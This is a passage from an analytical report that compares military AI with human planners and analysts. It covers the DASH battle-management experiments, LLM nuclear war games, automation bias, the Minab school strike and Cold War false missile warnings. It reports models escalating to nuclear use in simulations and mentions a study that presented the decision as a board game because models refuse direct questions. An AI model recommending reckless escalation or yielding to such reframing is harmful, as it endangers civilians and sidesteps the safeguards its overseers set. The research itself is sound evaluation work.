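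The speeds for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports his warning that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. He blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to do better.

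Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, was more positive, telling DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. He said a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid plans from about 70% to more than 90%.

At the same error rate, AI tools can leave a commander with many more unworkable plans than people would. At 70% validity, about 1,800 of 6,000 plans would not work, or 90 for each problem. People working at the pace General Claude described would write about 11 plans in that hour, and at the same error rate three or four of them would not work. The tools ranked their plans, so a commander might look only at the top few. The error rate among those plans would then be the one that matters, but Ohlund did not give it.

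DASH 3 produced the strongest published result for AI. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley 2026), the Air Force's official account, reports that six company teams and one military team built tools for American, Canadian and British operators. It found that 48% of the human plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% of the best tool's. If those numbers held in a real headquarters, they would support the premises that people err at a substantial rate and that AI errs less.

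Ohlund himself gave reasons for doubt when interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the staff problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other fields. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Because the real networks are classified, the staff also had to use unfamiliar substitutes. The software was also new to the scenario, and everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Ohlund said people forgot parts of it under pressure and the computer did not.

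This comparison is only partly unfair to the people, because war also presents tired staff with unfamiliar problems, and a tool that stores every missile's range would be useful then. But the 48% is the error rate of inexperienced planners working with unfamiliar equipment, so it should not be taken as the error rate of a trained staff.

The 97% figure also has problems. Before the test, the company behind that tool had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance. The comparison of 19 minutes for the human planners with under a minute for the tool leaves out the developers' preparation. The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with people's typical performance. A buyer can reasonably pick the best tool, but should then retest it on new problems, because a top score is partly luck.

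Part of the improvement from DASH 2 to DASH 3 may also come from an easier test. The errors General Claude described after DASH 2 involved weather and sensors. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. DASH 3 was therefore less likely to expose that kind of mistake.

It is also unclear how much of this evidence concerns foundation models. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (confident false statements) and mentioned the risks of language models that don't know military jargon, so at least some of the tools probably used such models. But a flaw that one change to an algorithm would fix sounds more like a flaw in conventional software. The Air Force has not named the companies.

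Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, all 13 would be right about 67% of the time.

The experiments continued in 2026, but without comparable accuracy figures. In May the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an event called MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but that decisions were much faster. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the gain. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, adds that the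 operators worked as evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them, and that the plans improved in number and quality during the second week. Working this closely with users is a good way to build software, but it makes for a poor evaluation because the people judging the tools had helped to shape them.

Even a flawless count of valid plans would not show whether the plans are wise, because a plan can respect every limit on fuel, range and time and still be a bad idea. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian army officer, warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics for this reason, and draws on the failures of Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War. To judge whether a plan is wise, someone has to guess how the enemy will respond.

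### Language models and national security experts

War games are the usual way to study such guesses. They put human players in complex situations for which there is little real-world data, according to War on the Rocks.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a war game in 48 teams, and had language models simulate teams playing the same game. The players advised the American president on a crisis near the Taiwan Strait in which small Chinese militia vessels confronted a US carrier group. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. The scenario had eight versions, which varied details such as the weapon's accuracy and China's posture. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o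 each simulated 80 games in each setup.

Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only about six human teams per version, the comparison could have missed sizable differences. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, resembled the experts most, so resemblance can't be a simple measure of skill.

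The models also differed from the experts in more worrying ways. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when it was told that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices. When the models simulated a discussion, the imaginary players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A commander who asked such a model to simulate a staff debate would seem to get several opinions but would miss the disagreement that makes a staff useful.

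All three models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions. GPT-4 already came close to the experts on one measure. Expert teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time. GPT-4 did so 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, and GPT-4o did so 86% of the time.

### Decisions without a correct answer

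Lamparth and colleagues designed their game so that no action, including doing nothing, was best. A best action would be hard to establish anyway, because the result of holding fire depends on what the other side does next, which someone has to invent in a game. It is also hard to learn the best action from real crises, because they are few, each happens only once, and a sensible decision can end badly. The experts' choices are informed opinions, so a model that departs from them has not necessarily made an error.

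The argument from human error assumes in part that analysts with AI make no more errors than analysts without it, but nobody can count the errors in crisis advice. Neither vendors nor critics can therefore show whether a model gives better or worse advice than a national security team. The war game does show that replacing the team with a model would change the advice, and that the advice would also depend on which model was used.

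Missile warning is different because whether missiles are on their way has a correct answer, so a warning model's error rate can be measured, at least in simulations. Evidence that a model sorts sensor data well should not count as evidence that it gives good advice about what to do next.

Testers can still check an adviser's consistency without an answer key. A reliable adviser should give the same advice when someone asks the same question twice or lists the options in another order. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models for this. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers put each resulting prompt to every model five times with the options shuffled. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts, and at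 least four agreed on 67%.

The 43% figure has no human baseline, because no human expert answered these questions five times. People contradict themselves too, so the figure alone doesn't show that the models are too erratic to advise anyone. Jensen and colleagues chose their multiple-choice format partly because it resembles survey experiments on nuclear use with human respondents. A researcher could therefore give the same scenarios to serving officers, repeat them some weeks later, and compare the officers' rate of agreement with the models'.

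### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most widely reported experiment of this kind. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne described them to the models without numbers.

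AI models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of simulated war games, and 76% of the games reached strategic nuclear threats, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the count as 20 of 21 games and reports three strategic strikes. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models never used the eight options for conceding something or surrendering. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

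Deadlines sharply changed GPT-5.2's behavior. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, usually because they exploited its restraint. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time and was willing to use nuclear weapons. An evaluator who tested it only without deadlines would have classified it as cautious.

No people played Payne's game, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95%. National leaders have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but they faced real consequences, unlike players in a game. Some of the rules also favored escalation. To represent accidents, the program randomly replaced some chosen actions with more aggressive ones, never milder ones, and 86% of games included at least one accident. The game gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant personality. Human players might have used nuclear weapons often under these rules too. Payne argues that such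 simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

Some older evidence supports a real difference between people and machines. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research on early American efforts to replace human players in war games with computer models. The computer models played more "rationally" but also used nuclear weapons more. Those programs resembled language models only in that they took the place of a person, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

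Two later studies from 2026 build on this line of work, but neither repeats Payne's game or adds human players. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers to escalation scenarios. Actual use was much rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in only 1.9% of answers, which seems to contradict Payne's 95%.

Part of the gap arises because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two decisions each, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of being nuclear use, about 96% of games would include nuclear use at least once. With a 1.9% chance, about 45% would. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, since one side's escalation provokes the other's, which would explain some of the rest of the gap. For a planner, a model that rarely recommends a nuclear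 strike in answer to a single question can still have a high chance of recommending one at some point in a long crisis.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested a single decision in different languages. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power on the final round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and never in Japanese. Telling it to reason only in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language.

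The set-up encouraged launches, because launching guaranteed victory and the prompt never mentioned civilians. Touchent also had to present the decision as a board game, since some models refuse when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore don't predict what a model would recommend in a command post. The jump from 40% to 93% is more relevant to assurance, because it came from a routine instruction about how to reason, which an office could add without thinking about safety.

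The historical record could serve as another human baseline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study built around a simulated dispute over Greenland, compares the models' actions with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The advantage of this baseline is that the human decisions were real. But the leaders knew things that no prompt contains, and the record includes no crisis that ended in global catastrophe.

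### People and AI together

Because armies say they will keep a person in charge, today's staff should be compared with people working with AI, rather than with AI alone (60% for Maven and 97% in DASH 3).

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and there were signs of gains in tasks where they created something, such as a text. Critics of military AI can cite the losses, because choosing a target is a decision.

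But for an army that gives AI to analysts who now work without it, the relevant comparison is between analysts with AI and analysts without it, rather than between the team and whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. The same meta-analysis also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. That supports the defenders of military models, although most of the tasks were civilian and the experiments predate current models.

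The result also depended on whether people or AI did better alone. In one experiment, on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who were good at the task seem to have known when to overrule the AI, while people who were bad at it overruled the AI when it was right. Tank recognition looks more like the bird task, since analysts scored 84% and Maven 60%.

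Whether analysts would get that gain depends on how they respond to a wrong suggestion. Suppose that their mistakes and Maven's are independent. Let *b* be the share of their own mistakes that they correct when Maven is right, and *a* the share of their correct answers that they abandon when Maven is wrong. The accuracy of the pair is then

0.84 + (0.60 × 0.16 × *b*) − (0.40 × 0.84 × *a*)

Analysts using Maven do better than analysts alone only if they can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. If they accept Maven's answer in half of all disagreements, the pair is right 72% of the time, much worse than the analysts' 84% alone. If they accept it in half of the disagreements where Maven is right and only a tenth of those where they are right, the pair reaches about 85%. If Maven drops to 30% in snow while the analysts still score 84%, accepting its answer in half of all disagreements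 brings the pair down to 57%.

An accurate confidence score on each suggestion could help users. But the Air Force model that Khlaaf cites reported 90% confidence and was right only 25% of the time, so an analyst who trusted its score would have done better without the tool. Major General Daniel Simpson called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data, according to Military Times.

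Automation bias makes *a* larger. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested it by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries a security-themed identification task, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's own overconfidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

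The participants were members of the public, and trained analysts may behave differently. Still, the pattern should worry a department that has quickly introduced AI to a very large number of people, many of whom probably have just enough experience to trust it too much. Participants' remarks from DASH 3 suggest the same pattern. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a skeptic, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust. Her trust may be well placed, but only a test with planted errors could show whether she would notice the flaws in such plans.

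Horowitz and Kahn's findings also suggest that training users more could reduce over-reliance. If over-reliance levels off among experienced users, an army could teach its staff where a given model fails before they use it on live targets. This would take much less time than retraining the model.

### What a fair human baseline requires

The test should use people who do the job, with their usual training, tools and supervisors. The 214 experts in the Taiwan game had suitable backgrounds, though with a bias towards the American perspective. The DASH 3 operators were military staff, but many of the problems lay outside their specialties. If a commander expects unfamiliar problems in war, evaluators should test both unfamiliar and routine problems and report the two scores separately.

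The experiments should also give people and machines the same cases and information, and count all the time each takes. The AI's total should include any hours the company spends cleaning data, unless the cleaning only has to happen once. For a sorting task, somebody outside the company must establish the right answers. Experienced officers should grade plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them, and at least two should grade the same plans so that readers can see how often the graders disagree.

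Testers should then assign cases at random to people working as they do now, to AI alone and to people with AI. In some of the third group's cases, they should plant errors in the AI's output. Their report should give the number of participants and the results for every tool, including the ones that did badly, and list dangerous errors separately from harmless ones. In a test for a nuclear warning post, the planted error would be the AI reporting a probable attack while the raw sensor data suggest otherwise, since that is the kind of false alarm a warning officer most needs to question.

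| Study | Human comparison | Known right answers | Scores people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven image test | Soldiers | Yes | No published score |
| DASH 3 | Military staff, often outside their specialty | Judged as valid or not | No published score |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts in 48 teams | None exist | No |
| Payne | None | None exist | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | None | None exist | No |
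| Touchent | None | None exist | No |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Various, mostly civilian | In most tasks | Yes |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | Yes | Yes |

No study in the table meets all the requirements. The military studies lack a score for people working with AI, and the studies that include one did not test soldiers on the systems they would use. Without a study that does both, defenders cannot claim that a planning staff makes fewer mistakes with AI than without it, and critics cannot infer from Maven's 60% that analysts who use it do worse.

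The Air Force is closest to filling this gap. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that a research unit recorded operators' performance and workload in DASH 2. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that assessed both baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools in the most recent DASH. That is nearly the right design, but the official account mentions only "process execution metrics" and doesn't give the share of workable plans for either set of runs. Publishing those two shares, and the number of crews they are based on, would take the Air Force very little effort.

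## Incident records of human analysts and older systems

Because there are so few experiments, both sides argue from accidents. Defenders of military AI are right that people and old equipment have a poor record. In 2026 American missiles hit a school on a site that an analyst had flagged as changed seven years earlier. In 1979 and 1980 computers at the US missile warning center falsely reported Soviet attacks. For much of the Cold War the United States kept nuclear weapons that did not meet its own safety criteria.

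### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is by Bloomberg reporters who spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Their report, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), says two missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. No other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

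The death toll is disputed. Early Iranian figures ranged from 168 to 180. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that only regime sources had confirmed these figures and that they did not match the number of new graves. UN investigators later cited the Minab prosecutor's lower count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. In November, lawyers for the families still put the toll at 168 in a Tehran court, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The counts of dead children are close, at 120 and 123, so most of the disagreement seems to be about how many adults died.

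The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

An American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the tool had no link to the official database that staff use to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark to commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years, and none corrected the database.

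That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and that congressional auditors pointed out its long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Targeting staff knew of the problem well before that. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

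This is good evidence that the old program has known faults, which is one premise of the argument about legacy systems. It is weaker evidence for replacing that program with a foundation model. The direct replacement for MIDB is MARS, and an ordinary link between two databases could have brought the 2019 remark to the target list. A programmer could also write a rule, without any AI, that flags any target whose latest image is more than a year old. A similar check may already have existed. According to *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that target intelligence was outdated. If that is right, the old system gave a useful warning and people overrode it.

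The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left commanders less time to finalize targets. Staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

Two checks that might have helped were optional. One is target vetting, in which staff confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether US Central Command did it. The other is a review by specialists in civilian harm. The Pentagon hired more of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, but Hegseth had since cut their teams by about 90%, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one. No member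 of that team looked at the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning.

The cuts matter more as the number of targets grows. At ten minutes a target, one specialist would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to review 1,000 targets. Ten specialists could do it in two long days. The officials did not claim that such a review would have identified the school, and it might not have, but the specialists' work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target.

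Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. An AI tool may look better than the analysts of 2026 partly because the military stopped training enough people.

### Would AI have caught the error?

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign to argue that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Their case is plausible because the compound was a "deliberate" target, chosen long in advance from a list that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find moving or unknown targets. The clues were also the kind software handles well. A program could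 have compared old and new images of the site, and an internet search would have turned up the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

These sources say that AI could have caught the error if someone had used it to check the target. According to Albergotti, reviewers who noticed an anomaly in the last day or two before a strike would normally have sent the target for a computer-vision comparison. It isn't clear whether anyone requested one for Minab. A reviewer with outdated information had little reason to, because the request depended on a person already suspecting a change, even though computer vision was the best tool for finding it.

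Later accounts complicate the claim, because AI was already part of the process. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators did not know why. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says.

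Palantir may well be right about its contract. An engineer would still record a hazard, because the standard definition of a system includes its users, and these users thought a check existed when it did not. If the analysts believed that Maven was checking the age of the data, they had a reason to check less carefully themselves. They could then have done worse with Maven than without it, even if the software worked as designed. Only the investigators could determine whether this happened at Minab, by asking the reviewers what they skipped and why.

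The role of the language model is even less clear. Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, while Albergotti describes its job as scanning and summarizing documents. Neither account establishes that Claude handled the Minab file. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. It would help just as much to know how many minutes each reviewer spent on the site, how many other targets that person had that day, and what date the screen showed for the imagery, which The New York Times reported was seven years old.

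After the strike, Palantir added a feature that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This supports the claim that AI can help, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how many false flags it raises and how many errors it misses. The Pentagon could find out by running the new software on the target list as it stood on 27 February, then manually checking the flagged sites and a random sample of the rest.

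Suppose such a list holds 1,000 targets, five of them wrong. The software catches four of the five and also flags 5% of the correct ones. People then have about 54 targets to examine, which takes 27 hours at half an hour each, far less than reviewing the whole list. That would be a gain, and the best case for AI at Minab. But the fifth wrong target now looks as if it has passed a check, so a hurried reviewer will probably give it less attention than before.

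Albergotti compares the case with driverless cars. He says they have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to confirm that. He also concedes that automation allows more strikes and "could in the grimmest case make deadly errors at scale".

### The official findings so far

The Pentagon has published almost none of its extensive findings on the school strike in Iran. By early March a preliminary review had concluded that the United States was probably responsible, and that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation, for which Admiral Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside his command. The general submitted the report for review in April. Meanwhile, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school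 strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike.

Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. In June, senators proposed to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), and the House defense policy bill would require the final report within 30 days of completion. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would be held until after the elections. As of 22 November, the official causes had still not been published, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic.

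The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official body to have published its conclusions. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Its 18-page report is not binding (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The mission applied a legal test of whether the Americans took enough care, so its finding does not establish how much Maven contributed.

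Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. Albergotti's sources in March blamed people, while Bloomberg's in September described a cascade of failures that included heavy reliance on AI. Both accounts can be true. Some people let the record go stale, and others then trusted a process built on it. Minab is evidence that human analysts make terrible mistakes, but it is poor evidence of how they perform without AI, because these analysts had it.

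The strike may also have been a common-cause failure, since any analyst, lawyer or commander who relied on the classification in the database would have repeated its error. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a hearing where witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. An approver needs a second source, such as a recent photograph, and time to look at it.

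### False attacks on the warning screens

Officers at the US missile warning center had that kind of second source, and it stopped two serious errors. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, ran the center from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979 a large Soviet missile attack appeared on its screens and on those at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

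The attack was a training scenario that had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites that supplied the computers, and none had detected a launch. Within minutes the officers concluded that the warning was false.

On 3 June 1980 there was another false warning, with a different cause. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing, and displays at different command posts did not agree. Bomber crews started their engines while officers again checked the sensors, which showed nothing. It happened again three days later, and engineers traced both false warnings to a faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, in a communications device. NORAD continually sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. These had the format of a real warning with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip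 was turning some of the zeros into twos.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the failures in a 1981 report and criticized the Air Force's management of a long modernization program. The program had left NORAD with computers poorly suited to missile warning. They were the standard model for military command posts, and NORAD had to adapt them. NORAD had also been running tests on its live warning system because it had no separate test facility. It later built one, and engineers added checks to catch corrupted messages.

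A vendor could fairly call these computers a poor baseline, with three false attacks in seven months, but nobody relied on them alone. The system also included satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars that pick up missiles later in flight, and officers at several posts who could telephone one another. Each time the computers failed, the whole system recovered, although the alert measures were themselves dangerous because Soviet observers might have noticed them. A replacement has to recover as reliably as that system did and make no more errors than the computers. Individual judgment can matter too, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but the officers in Colorado had independent evidence to judge by.

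A language model could easily weaken this arrangement. If it combines the satellite and radar data into a single summary, and the warning officer can check that summary only by asking the same model, the officer no longer has two independent sources with which to catch an error. An engineer would want the officer to have direct access to each sensor. Adding safeguards is not always enough, since the test messages that carried the false warnings of 1980 were themselves a safeguard.

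Practice probably helped as well. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the false alerts, counted 147 conferences that officers held to evaluate possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, or about two a week. A model that filtered out most of these ambiguous cases would save the officers time, but they would have less practice at doubting warnings when a convincing false one arrived.

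### Old nuclear weapons and a new safety standard

In the third case the older equipment did fall below standard, and engineers could state the shortfall precisely. In 1968 the Pentagon adopted stricter criteria for preventing accidental detonation. One required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a plane crash be no more than one in a million. In the early 1970s Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, concluded that it could not show that many older weapons met the criteria. Fire was a particular worry, because heat can melt insulation and let stray electricity reach circuits that should be unpowered.

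To prevent this, Sandia's engineers developed a design that puts the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier against stray current. Current can pass the barrier only through "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a distinctive signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. "Weak links", components essential to detonation, are built to fail in a fire before the strong links do, so the weapon cannot detonate. An engineer can examine each part of this safety argument separately, without waiting for an accident, but nobody can yet inspect a language model that way.

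Starting in 1974, Sandia urged the government to refit the older weapons or retire them. Robert Peurifoy, one of its senior engineers, spent more than 15 years arguing for this. The military did not deny that the new design was safer, but objected that refitting would divert money from newer weapons and take old ones out of service, and that some of those were due for retirement anyway. It could also point out that no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

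That last point relied on the incident record, which is weak evidence here. The Pentagon lists 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, but by the rule of three this shows only that the chance of an explosion in each accident was below about 9%, while the criterion was one in a million. Even that limit is too low, since some of the weapons were not carrying the nuclear material needed for such an explosion. Sandia had to base its case on the design because the record could never have been long enough to show that the criterion was met.

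In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the nuclear arsenal. One concern was a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert, which stood fueled and ready to take off, because an engine fire could have reached the warheads. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had these missiles removed from the bombers that June, before the panel reported. In December the panel found that a large part of the stockpile still lacked the modern design and recommended that the government fix or retire those weapons. The end of the Cold War then made it much cheaper to comply. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in September 1991, and many of the older weapons were retired without a refit.

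The government did not address all of the panel's concerns. The panel also questioned the safety of the Navy's Trident II missile, whose newest warhead used a more sensitive conventional explosive and sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate. Safer materials were heavier or less powerful and would have reduced the missile's range or payload and cost more money, and the Navy kept the existing design.

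This history partly supports defenders of military AI. Officials held new weapons to a standard that old ones missed for two decades, which is the double standard that vendors complain about, and replacing an old weapon was often the quickest way to make the arsenal safer. But officials kept the one-in-a-million criterion for new designs rather than accept weapons only slightly better than the old ones, and the old weapons gradually met it or left service. By the same reasoning, the faults of MIDB are a reason to finish MARS, but they don't reduce the evidence that a foundation model needs.

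That approach was slow, and for 16 years after Sandia's first appeal, crews worked beside weapons that Sandia's engineers thought unsafe. If a foundation model could have replaced such equipment in one year, with good evidence that it was safer, insisting on perfection would have been a mistake. Sandia had such evidence for its new design, but nobody has published comparable evidence for a foundation model used in targeting or warning.

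### From incidents to error rates

Incidents show clearly how a system fails. An accuracy score would not have revealed that an analyst's remark could sit for seven years in a tool with no link to the target list, or that a test message could turn into an attack warning. Investigators can also see which check stopped an error, as the sensor sites did in 1979, and which checks repeated it.

Incident records can't establish how often analysts or models err, because an error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of decisions, and usually both are unknown. In Iran, for example, the Pentagon reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war. If the school in Minab were the only mistake among them, the error rate would be 0.008%, which falls within SIL 4. That figure isn't credible. The Minab strike became known because so many children died there in daylight, in a building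 with a website. An empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot, or a launcher that analysts overlooked, would probably never come to light. The UN mission also examined a strike on the town of Lamerd, on the same day as the Minab strike, that killed 22 people.

Listing the disasters of earlier wars also does not show how their rate compares with this one. The Kabul strike of 2021, which came before language models were in use, and the Minab strike both followed from mistaken identification. But the two campaigns differed in the number of targets, the time for review and the quality of the intelligence, and two strikes do not show how the thousands of decisions between them turned out.

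Reviewers from outside Central Command could count the correct decisions, because the Pentagon has the list of targets it struck. They could draw 300 targets at random and compare each with images taken shortly before the strike. If they found no wrong targets, the error rate would be below about 1% by the rule of three, and if they found 15, it would be around 5%. They could do the same for an earlier campaign that did not use Maven. The two campaigns would still differ in other ways, and some buildings are hard to identify from above even in hindsight. But the reviews would provide the first error rate measured from real strikes for the "people err too" argument, and Central Command could begin without waiting for the Minab report.

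## Systems fielded in a hurry and the rules for emergency waivers

In war a commander may reasonably want a system before anyone has finished testing it. American military rules allow this if a named official accepts the remaining risk. Early fielding has had mixed results. In 1960 a new American radar registered the rising Moon as a missile attack. A rushed order for armored trucks in 2007 saved soldiers' lives, though estimates of how many vary.

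### Who may accept a risk

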